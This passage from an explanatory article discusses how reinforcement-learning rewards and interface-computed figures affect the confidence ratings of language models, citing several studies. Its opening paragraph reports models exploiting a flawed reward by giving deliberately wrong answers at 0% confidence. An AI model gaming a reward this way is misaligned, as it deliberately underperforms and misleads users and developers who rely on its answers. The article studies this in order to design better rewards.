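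Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that a flawed reward formula can teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose. If the penalty in the formula above counts double, an honest attempt at a question with a 30% chance of success earns an average of −0.12. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, and its confidence is perfectly accurate. Tan, Lin and colleagues found models exploiting flawed rewards in this way on practical datasets. The formula that Damani and colleagues used avoids this problem because an honest attempt earns, on average, the square of its chance of success, which is never below zero.

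The same formula also connects commitment with correctness. If a user wants an answer only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right, a suitable reward would be 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −9 for a wrong answer, so that the expected reward for committing is positive only above 90%. For a pub-quiz question, the user might set the limit at 20%, and the reward for a wrong answer should then be −0.25. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rescales such rewards and averages them over every possible limit, which again gives the formula of Damani and colleagues. A figure that reflects commitment can therefore also be the chance that the answer is right, provided the model has learned to commit at the right point for every level of risk, which the models in Kumaran's tests evidently hadn't.

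It is unknown whether calibration training closes Kumaran's gap. One way to find out would be to repeat the commit-or-abstain test on one model before and after the training. Kumaran suggests that developers may need to train the internal state behind both the ratings and the decision to abstain, not just the reported figure.

### Figures that the interface computes

Developers can show users a number computed from token probabilities, a separate classifier or the model's past results instead of the one the model writes. These numbers won't necessarily track the same thing as the written figure. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, older models wrote figures above 80, in multiples of five, whether their answers were right or wrong. Their token probabilities were more often above 80% for right answers than for wrong ones.

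Computed figures aren't always better, though. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, token probabilities were nearly as badly calibrated as the model's written figures, because the model usually reached an answer while reasoning and was then almost certain to write it down. In Kumaran's reasoning models, written ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

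A simpler correction uses past results. If GPT-5.6 Sol writes 98% on a certain kind of question and is right 82% of the time, the interface can display 82% and could label it "answers like this have been right 82% of the time". But if nearly all the answers received the same figure, it wouldn't help users choose which ones to check. The interface would also have to identify the kind of question, because this model needed almost no correction on portraits and a very large one on conjectures.
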